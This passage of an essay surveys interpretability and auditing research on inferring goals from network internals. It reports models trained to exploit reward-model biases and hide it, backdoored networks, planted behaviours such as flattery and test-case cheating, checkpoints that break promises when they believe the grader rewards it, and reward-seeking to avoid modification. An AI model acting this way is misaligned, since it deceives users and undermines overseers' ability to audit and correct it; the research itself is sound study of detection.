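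*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks that other researchers introduced for probes. The first gives words random labels and tests whether a probe can learn those too. If it can, its success on the real labels may just be memorisation. The second removes the direction the probe uses from the activations and measures how much the model's performance changes.

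Removing activations can also mislead, because it can show that a model depends on certain units without showing what information they carry. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect, so the model depended on the selected units. But replacing their activations with values from questions about other countries hardly changed the lead. The units had nearly the same activations for every question, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

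Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent something:

- The activations contain information about it.
- The network uses that information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- The activations can misrepresent it, so copying them from another input can make the network respond as if the thing were there.

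An unused time of day meets only the first condition. As far as the tests could show, Yavuz's 12 units met neither the first nor the third, even though removing them did harm.

### Choosing between explanations

One response to these results is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a physical system in different terms but make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either. Chen and colleagues likewise regard each of their circuits as a real and causally relevant part of how GPT-2 does the task, though not the only one. Steering can also be useful even if many vectors work equally well, because developers can check its effects directly.

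How much one working explanation helps depends on what someone wants to do. One effective steering vector is enough to change a model's tone. But an auditor who wants to show that a model cannot produce some harmful behaviour has to account for every part that could produce it, including parts outside the circuit they found.

Other researchers want stricter tests, which can reduce the number of explanations. Using one search method, Chen and colleagues found that the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. They think the extra connections may serve the model's general output rather than the task itself. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also give a causal reason for omitting any part.

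Stricter causal tests still need an assumption about how a network stores information. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any invertible function, however complicated, to translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm then matches every network perfectly. Roughly, if each input produces different activations, a complicated enough translation can recover the input and compute the algorithm's steps itself. They also got perfect scores on the task with Mary and John using language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

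Most researchers avoid this result by allowing only linear translations. But some information may have a nonlinear form, and the interchange test provides no way to decide how complicated a translation to allow. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, prefers to address the problem during training, for example by requiring networks to respond smoothly to small changes, so that their internals are less arbitrary.

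Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a trained network has a unique underlying explanation, which researchers can approach by requiring the steps of their explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, as well as its outputs. They argue that it would be a miracle if an explanation did this without being roughly true. This requirement can settle some disputes. In the XOR network, the reading in which the unit's activation falls as the number of 1s rises describes the three ranges of activations better than "not both" or "neither" does. But the argument from miracles supports any explanation that predicts the activations well. It gives no reason to choose between two that do so equally well, so it doesn't establish that the best explanation is unique.

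For such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes standards from the philosophy of science. The most important are that an explanation should be simple, succeed on new cases, and be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between its fit to the evidence and its complexity. These are good reasons to prefer one explanation to another, but they may leave more than one. Two quite different explanations can both be hard to vary, because the test compares each only with slightly changed versions of itself. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues either, and they doubt that we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit.

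### Whether several explanations would mean several goals

Suppose one explanation is that the drone trained to land beside cows steers towards cows, and another is that it steers towards grass. The explanations predict different landings when the cows are on a beach, so they can't both be right, and flying the drone there would show which is wrong.

Two explanations that correctly predict what the network does on every input must also predict the same landing place for the drone. All 45,543 explanations of the XOR network give the same four outputs. So if a goal is defined only as what a system would bring about in each situation, the goal can be identifiable even when the explanation is not. But researchers usually check explanations of large models on a limited set of inputs. Chen and colleagues tested their circuits on particular kinds of sentence, and circuits that agree on those could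 behave differently on others.

The answer is less clear if having a goal requires a particular internal process, such as the explicit search that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The drone might compare possible landing places and pick the one with the most grass, or it might follow a set of habits that always lead to grass. Both explanations could predict every landing correctly, but the drone has a mesa-objective only if the first is true. Interchange interventions could help decide between them, because if the drone does compare places, changing the result of the comparison should change where it lands.

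Alternative circuits can also make a goal harder to remove. If two parts of the drone's network can each steer it towards grass, an auditor who finds and disables one may see no change in where it lands.

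## What has been read from networks about their training and hidden aims

A network that has many valid explanations can still contain clear traces of its training. Researchers have used such traces to identify the optimizer that trained a network, the subject of its most recent training data, and an unwanted behavior that someone had deliberately given it.

Some of these successes are weaker evidence than others that a network's goals can be read from its internals. Suppose an auditor can tell a drone trained to land beside cows from one trained to land beside the barn. The two drones were rewarded for different behavior, so we would expect their weights to differ. Telling a drone that pursues cows from one that pursues grass is much harder when both earned full reward on every flight.

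### The method of training

Neuroscientists want to know what rule the brain uses to adjust the connections between its cells. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) used artificial networks to find out which measurements could reveal such a rule. They compared four learning rules. Two, Adam and gradient descent with momentum, use the true gradient but turn it into weight updates differently. The other two send error signals back through a separate set of weights, so they only approximate the gradient.

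The researchers trained 1,056 networks with various architectures, tasks and seeds. During training, they recorded summary statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights and activations. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the learning rule from these records, a task where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier rarely confused any two rules, and it still did well on architectures that weren't in its training data. When classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse Adam with momentum.

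These classifiers detected the rule that training used to calculate its updates, not the training objective. Nayebi and colleagues varied the objective to check that the rules were still recognisable. In one of the hardest tests, they trained a classifier on networks that had been trained with labelled data, then applied it to networks trained with a loss that needs no labels. The difficulty suggests that the loss also affects the statistics, but the researchers didn't try to identify the loss from them. Their classifiers also had records from the whole of training, whereas an auditor may have only the final weights.

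In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings, then trained other networks to predict those settings from the saved weights alone. These networks could predict much about the set-up from a short run of consecutive weights, and the method of choosing the starting weights was the easiest setting to predict. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by contrast, classifiers could not identify from raw weights which of two tasks a linear network had learned, but they were trained on at most 1,000 networks.

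All 16,000 image classifiers were trained with cross-entropy, so this experiment can't show whether an auditor could infer the loss from the weights. The settings did include which of five image datasets each network was trained on. An auditor who knows the data can infer much about the objective, since a network trained on labelled digits presumably learned to recognise digits. Knowing the data wouldn't help distinguish the cow recogniser from the grass recogniser, because both were trained on the same pictures with the same labels.

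### How many weights change

Besides reinforcement learning, developers often give language models supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference methods such as DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

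An auditor with both sets of weights could apparently tell the two kinds of objective apart by counting. But the two kinds of training usually also use different data. Supervised fine-tuning often uses answers written by people or other models, while reinforcement learning often uses the model's own. Mukherjee and colleagues also looked at cases that break this pattern.

| Training method | Training data | Weights unchanged |
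|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Selected answers from the model itself | 91.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, in repeated rounds | Selected answers from the model itself | 69.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Unfamiliar answers | 6.8% |
| DPO | Answers like those the model had already learned from | 81.4% |
| DPO, two models | Unfamiliar answers | 6.8% and 7.7% |

The number of unchanged weights therefore depends more on where the data came from than on the objective. One reason is that familiar answers lead to smaller updates. In the cow recogniser, the slope for each weight was (p − y) × x. If the correct label is 1 and the unit gives it a probability of 0.98, p − y is −0.02. If the unit gives it 0.02, p − y is −0.98, and the slope is 49 times as steep for the same input.

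The comparison isn't fully controlled, because several of the models came from different developers who used different settings. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, and the models store their weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase smaller changes. The count therefore depends partly on how small the changes were, and training with smaller steps would seem to leave more weights unchanged.

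Which weights change is not a reliable sign of the objective either. When two DPO runs differed only in their seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. A run that differed from a DPO run in seed, data and reinforcement learning method still changed 59% of the weights that the DPO run changed, compared with 23% expected by chance. Both runs started from the same model, which seems to have influenced which weights changed.

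None of these comparisons involved two rewards that agreed throughout training, as the mathematics tutors' rewards did. Counting how many weights changed couldn't distinguish those tutors.

### The subject of the training data

Further training on a narrow subject can leave a trace that people can read as words. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared language models from before and after such training:

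1. They gave both models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. For each of the first few tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the later model's, and averaged the differences over all the texts.
3. They inserted the average difference into the model's activations on a specially designed prompt and recorded which tokens it made most probable. They also used the difference as a steering vector while the model wrote.

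One model was trained on documents containing false facts about baking cakes. The most probable token was "Culinary", even though the web text was unrelated to baking. Another model acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers, and its probable tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and later models. It identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but didn't have the results did so for 39%.

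These traces were probably so clear because every training example concerned the same subject. A model can then reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time, even when the text is about something else. Removing this constant signal made the models worse at predicting their special training data, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The method therefore works best on the kind of training researchers use to plant a trait, and is much less useful for learning how a typical model acquired its habits.

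The study also didn't compare two aims that the same data could have produced. A word such as "Culinary" shows the subject of the documents but not whether the model will recommend the false baking method or warn people against it.

### A language model that reads weights

Both fine-tuning studies compared a model with an earlier version of itself. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to do without the earlier version. They trained a language model with three billion weights, which they call an oracle, to answer questions about networks with about 2,000 weights each. The oracle receives the smaller network's weights as part of its input.

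The researchers first checked whether a language model could use the weights at all by asking it to predict a tiny network's output. When it had to simulate one block of the network in a single pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%. A classifier given only the block's input, and not its weights, would have scored 45.1%, so the language model was using a shortcut. They then split the calculation into steps and combined the results with ordinary code, which raised accuracy to 99%.

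They next trained an oracle to look for backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. They trained it on about 4,400 networks that had harmless peculiarities, such as units that never become active, but no backdoors. They then tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. For one standard kind of backdoor, the oracle gave a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time. For a mixture of four kinds, the figure was 81%.

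In the same test, a hand-designed formula scored 93% on the kind of backdoor it suited, slightly better than the oracle's 89%. But on another kind it scored 45%, which is worse than guessing, while the oracle scored 77%.

The oracle would still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, an auditor who checked 10,000 networks would catch 94 of the 100 backdoored ones and wrongly flag 1,980 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have a backdoor.

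Kabra and colleagues think the oracle detects statistical side effects of a backdoor instead of the backdoor itself. Its success on these networks is therefore compatible with the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. Training had also taught the backdoored networks a response that the clean ones never learned, so the oracle had to detect a planted difference, not distinguish between two goals that fitted the same training.

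### A model with a hidden objective

In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, four teams looked for an aim that researchers had hidden in a language model. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The aim was to exploit the biases of reward models, which are networks that score answers in place of human judges. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise and repeats the training on an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model first trained on documents about 52 invented biases, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. Further training then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases and taught it not to reveal what it was doing.

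The replication included a test to distinguish two goals that would have earned the same reward in the second stage of training. The model might have learned dozens of separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes and recommending films, or it might have learned a single aim, to do whatever reward models favour. To tell these apart, the researchers had left five biases out of that stage, although the model had read about them in the documents. After DPO, the model exploited these five more often too, which is evidence for the single aim.

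The result also depended on the training method. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers instead of DPO, the model was worse at extending its behaviour to the five biases. The same scoring rule selected the answers in both cases, so an auditor who knew only that rule couldn't have predicted how far the behaviour would spread.

Besides this behavioural test, the researchers examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. From the 20 features most active on their chosen prompts, they picked out one that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population or recommending a film. The same feature was active on the documents that described the biases. This is what we would expect if a single mechanism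 produced many of the habits.

However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the original model, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor might not have guessed what it meant. A feature can also be active at the right moments without causing the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an audit with human teams, and they aren't sure that finding the feature would have helped such an audit.

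A later paper, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), found many of the planted biases without using activations. The method ran this model and the original Llama on ordinary text and compared the logits they gave to every possible next token. It noted the tokens whose logits had risen most at each position, then counted which tokens appeared most often across all positions. The top 50 included "AI", "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. Kocher and colleagues could connect tokens on the list to at least a third of the 52 biases. Running the method on Spanish and multilingual text produced names of colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

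These connections are easier to make for someone who already has the list of biases. An auditor who saw only "decimal" would still have to work out that the model adds unnecessary decimal places, and why. The tokens might also come mainly from the documents. A model trained on documents about the biases that never learned to exploit them might produce similar tokens, so the tokens are better evidence of the documents a model was trained on than of its aims.

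### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing auditing tools on one model can't show which of them work in general, so *AuditBench* provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter the user in almost every conversation, while others do something unusual only in certain situations, such as expressing doubts about AI regulation when a specific law comes up. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, two on documents describing it and two on conversations demonstrating it. One model in each pair also received stronger training not to confess.

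An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool in which a second language model wrote many different openings for the audited model to continue.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words). The table compares their average results with those from ordinary conversation.

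| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Hardly changed, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

The March 2026 announcement of *AuditBench* concludes that white-box tools help "primarily on easier targets". Some gains were large. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 with the best black-box tool.

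A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent. One model had learned to cheat at programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, a tool produced false leads. A steering vector meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. These failures partly reflect the agent's skill, so a better investigator might do better with the same tools.

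Some of the 56 models learned a behaviour from documents and others learned the same behaviour from conversations, which also allows a comparison that most audits can't make. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts a model's original weights from its later ones, breaks each matrix of differences into simple patterns, and keeps only the strongest. This greatly improved results for the models trained on documents, but results for those trained on conversations stayed close to the baseline. As with the number of changed weights, the trace depended heavily on the training data, even when the planted behaviour was the same.

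*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for a suspected hidden behaviour by training models on blatant examples of it while adjusting only a small random fraction of the weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. The size of the fraction matters because neither model learns anything if too few weights can change, and both learn the behaviour if all of them can.

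Researchers first made five pairs of models. One model in each pair behaved badly only when told that nobody would review its answers, and the other never did. Ten standard attempts to draw out the behaviour failed to distinguish the models in a pair. When they trained 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly in every pair. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they were based on, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviours.

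Kane and colleagues then tested behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The researchers trained the model on examples of each behaviour, once updating 5% of the adjustable weights and once updating all of them. With 5%, false claims about running code reached 64% of their score with all the weights updated, while the other two behaviours scored zero.

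This method can therefore detect a tendency that arose in ordinary training if the auditor already suspects it, but it doesn't reveal the goal behind the tendency. Qwen might claim to have run code because it is trying to please the user, or because it is imitating programmers who describe their results. The method also can't distinguish between two networks with identical weights.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

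In the drone example, telling a drone that pursues reward from one that pursues cows required a cardboard cow. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created a similar conflict by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

Their simplest tests concern programming style. In the language Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The test has three steps:

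1. Train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, which describe a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often they use comprehensions.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model follows the users instead. The documents describe what the grader and the users want but never how a model responds, because otherwise the model might just imitate the behaviour it had read about.

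The documents need to state both preferences. In an early version of the test, they described only one party's wishes, and models inferred everyone else's. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law and started using comprehensions. A model whose only aim is to help users might similarly assume that users like whatever the grader rewards.

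To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version learned its aim less thoroughly, and that the original model already favoured the grader.

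The researchers next looked for an aim that, unlike these, nobody had planted. They tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to everything they read.

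The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can finish the job only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
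|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so it may already have been acting on something like that belief.

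Of all these studies, this one comes closest to separating two goals that had fitted the same training. All four checkpoints came from a single run, so the differences between them reflect what the model had learned by each point rather than differences between runs. But the two goals may not have fitted the training equally well. If the grader sometimes rewarded answers that the developers didn't want, training would have favoured reward-seeking directly. Results from two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests suggest that this matters. On one measure, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

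The test assumes that the documents change only the model's beliefs about the different parties. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models broadly before and after this training, so they can't rule out other changes. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because a model may learn the facts in the documents without recalling them during a task. The o3 results come from one training run, and the model was tested mostly on short programming tasks.

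This test measures behaviour, but there is related evidence from inside another model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which probes showed that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy it was to cheat on them. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The model was therefore using this representation, unlike the cow recogniser, which represented the time of day without using it. But a model whose aim was to help its users might also use information about the grader, for example to work out what an unclear task required.

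Even clear evidence that a model seeks reward is compatible with more than one goal. The model might want reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward to keep its developers from changing it so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their test doesn't distinguish them, because both models would adjust to a new belief about the grader. The two could behave differently once the grader lost its power over the model's future, because the second model would then have no further reason to satisfy it.

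## Is there a fact about the goal when two networks match?

Suppose two developers train agents on CoinRun levels where the coin always touches the wall at the right end. One developer rewards reaching the coin and the other rewards reaching the wall behind it. The rewards agree throughout training, so if the developers use the same seed, their agents end up with bit-for-bit identical weights. Do the two agents have the same goal?

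Even if we know from the training records which reward each developer used, we still have to decide whether one agent is after the coin and the other is after the wall, which depends on what a goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks mathematicians for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure. Here are four candidate definitions of "goal", with what each implies about the two files.

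| What determines the goal | Do the agents have the same goal? | What an inspector can learn from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The training history | Perhaps not | Not enough, because the answer also depends on training records |
| Behaviour in all possible situations | Yes | What the agent does in any situation the inspector tries |
| An internal representation that steers choices | They have the same representation, but its meaning is disputed | Whether there is such a representation, and what it affects |
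| The interpretation that best predicts the agent | Yes, or the same tie between interpretations | How well each interpretation predicts the agent |

A language model can also pick up a goal from its input. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent. So two copies of the same model might pursue different goals if their instructions differ. This complication doesn't apply to the CoinRun agents, which have no instructions.

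### What training selected for

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its habitat are usually flies. When one passes, something in the frog's brain becomes active. This activity could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". A frog that snaps at a rolling pellet has made a mistake if the activity means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

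The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories in which the meaning of a mental representation depends on functions, and a trait's function is usually whatever natural selection favoured it for. Jerry Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always go together, a frog does as well by snapping at one as at the other, so selection can't favour one over the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump and thump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function.

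This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties had a causal role. The frog's eyes responded to something small, dark and moving, and the food kept the frog alive. Ruth Millikan's theory emphasises the conditions under which the systems that use a signal do their job, which suggests that the frog's signal means food. Karen Neander's theory emphasises what the visual system could respond to. On her account, evolution can't have selected the system for detecting nutritional value, because it couldn't detect it, so the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing".

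Reward in CoinRun plays the role that food plays for the frog. One agent was rewarded for touching the coin and the other for touching the wall. If the source of the reward determines the goal, the agents have different goals. Neander's theory is about perception, but similar reasoning would give both agents the same goal, because their networks responded to the same features of the screen throughout training. People can therefore agree that history determines an agent's goal and still disagree about whether these two agents have the same one.

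Training history might also determine whether a network has a goal at all. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents with goals because it selects actions for what they lead to later. Supervised learning only corrects each output separately. A network trained this second way to copy an agent's every action would behave the same as the agent but, on Butlin's account, would have no goal. If the copy also happened to end up with the same weights, a third developer would own a network identical to the other two but without a goal. Butlin says that this is only one sense of "goal", and not an account of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

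The best-known objection to historical theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman. By coincidence, particles in a swamp form an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy talks like Davidson and his friends notice nothing, but it has no history of evolution or learning, so historical theories imply that it has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this hard to believe. Fred Dretske tried to make it easier to accept with a story about a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his car. The needle of the duplicate's "fuel gauge" doesn't move, but Dretske thought it would be wrong to call the gauge broken, since nobody designed it to measure anything. Other defenders say that a theory of meaning only has to explain real creatures, just as a theory of water doesn't have to cover an imaginary liquid that merely looks like water.

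That defence is weaker for software, where identical things with different histories don't require a miracle. Many storage systems save space by keeping one copy of identical files. If a company stored both agents this way, the remaining file would have two histories. If the source of the reward determines the goal, it is unclear whether this file's goal is to reach the coin, the wall or both, and the agent would behave the same way in each case.

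Historical theories also give different results for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models, especially those trained further on human feedback, have the right causal history for their internal states to refer to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* considers the same kind of theory and concludes that this training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs instead. The dispute resembles the difference between the tutor rewarded for truth and the one rewarded for agreement. An inspector would need to know how each model was trained and also choose between theories of meaning.

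### What the agent would do

If an agent's goal depends only on its behaviour in all possible situations, two agents with identical files must have the same goal, because they give the same outputs for the same inputs. That goal may not be either of the ones the developers rewarded. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained ran past the coin and through the end wall, so by this definition both of our agents might have the goal of moving right.

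*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes behaviourism, which identifies desires with dispositions to behave, from dispositionalism, which can also include mental dispositions such as what the system pays attention to. Two networks with identical weights would share those mental dispositions too.

An inspector can run the network in situations that would be impossible to arrange in the world, but still has to distinguish its goals from its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues asked the language model gpt-oss-20b to find its way to a goal square on a grid. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. Only about 3% of the model's moves were wasted, but three quarters of those were towards the key, and it picked up the key in 17% of runs. When there were two equally short routes and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up 67% of the time. These results could mean that the model had some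 desire for the key or that it wrongly expected the key to be useful.

As in inverse reinforcement learning, behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, such as perfect generalisation to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

### What steers its choices

Some researchers think a goal is a state inside the agent that represents an outcome and steers the agent towards it. The mesa-objective of Hubinger and colleagues is a goal of this kind. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes three conditions that others have proposed for desires. The state must have content that the world can match or fail to match, cause behaviour, and combine with the agent's beliefs so that the agent tends to do what it believes will bring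 the outcome about. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that interpreting AI systems in terms of beliefs and desires is important because this is the main way we explain people.

This definition gives an inspector something to look for. In their grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map from the model's activations, including the model's position and the goal square. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map can help separate goals from mistakes, because an agent that goes the wrong way may still be pursuing its goal using an inaccurate map.

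The two CoinRun files contain exactly the same internal states, with the same effects. But we can't tell what a state means just by finding that it steers the agent. In training, the coin, the wall and the end of the level always appeared together, so the network might have one state for all three. Asking whether this state means "coin" or "wall" would then be like asking whether the frog sees a fly or a small, dark, moving thing. David Papineau argues that for creatures without separate beliefs and desires, such questions have no definite answer.

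Friedman and Duede describe a similar problem with probes for truth. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on sentences labelled true or false, and almost all the true ones are widely believed by experts. The probe may then be detecting expert opinion. The researcher can test this with true sentences that experts don't believe, just as an inspector can move the coin away from the wall and see whether the state still becomes active. But no test would satisfy someone who thinks history determines what a state means. They could accept that the two files give the same result every time and still say the state means "coin" in one and "wall" in the other.

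### Which interpretation predicts best

We can often predict a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. If having a goal just means that such predictions work well, we can find an agent's goal by comparing how well different goals predict its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues cite a measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and others that builds on this idea.

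Suppose an agent comes to 100 forks in new levels. The wall is always to the right, and the coin is to the left at half the forks and to the right at the other half. The agent goes right 96 times, including 48 of the 50 times when the coin is to the left. The interpretation "it wants the wall" predicts 96 choices correctly, while "it wants the coin" predicts only 50, which is no better than guessing. But if the coin had always been to the right, as in training, both interpretations would have predicted 96. The best interpretation therefore depends on which situations we include.

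"It wants to go right" also predicts 96 choices, and tests on levels without a solid end wall could distinguish it from "it wants the wall". If two interpretations predicted equally well in every situation, a follower of Dennett could say that no further fact makes one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dennett saw no problem with such indeterminacy in cases like the frog's.

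This approach also gives Swampman beliefs and desires, since they help to predict what he does. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an essay about meaning, calls something "structurally-optimized" if assuming a purpose helps to predict its features, and "historically-optimized" if some process actually shaped it for that purpose. A drawback of relying on structure alone, according to the essay, is that drifting gas particles that happened to spell "1+1=2" would mean something. The essay does not choose between the two criteria.

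For someone deciding whether to run a network, its structure seems more important than its training history. A file with the same weights that formed by chance would play CoinRun exactly as the trained agents do. Once an inspector has all the weights, the history adds no information about what the network will output for a given input, although it may suggest which inputs to try. History matters more for judging whether an agent has malfunctioned, because that requires a standard for what it was supposed to do.

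### Grue emeralds and the meaning of "plus"

The philosopher Marcus Arvan has argued that nobody can reliably find out what even a single language model has learned. His argument draws on two older puzzles.

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about prediction. In one version, an emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colours for emeralds first dug up in 2031.

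We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose we define "bleen" by swapping green and blue in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with these two words would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if someone examines it before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a similar puzzle about following a rule. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All your past answers fit both rules. Explaining that you meant to count two heaps together doesn't settle the matter, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count"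 in the same way. What you would say doesn't settle it either, because people sometimes make mistakes, and then their answers differ from what their rule requires. The sceptic concludes that there was no fact about which rule you meant.

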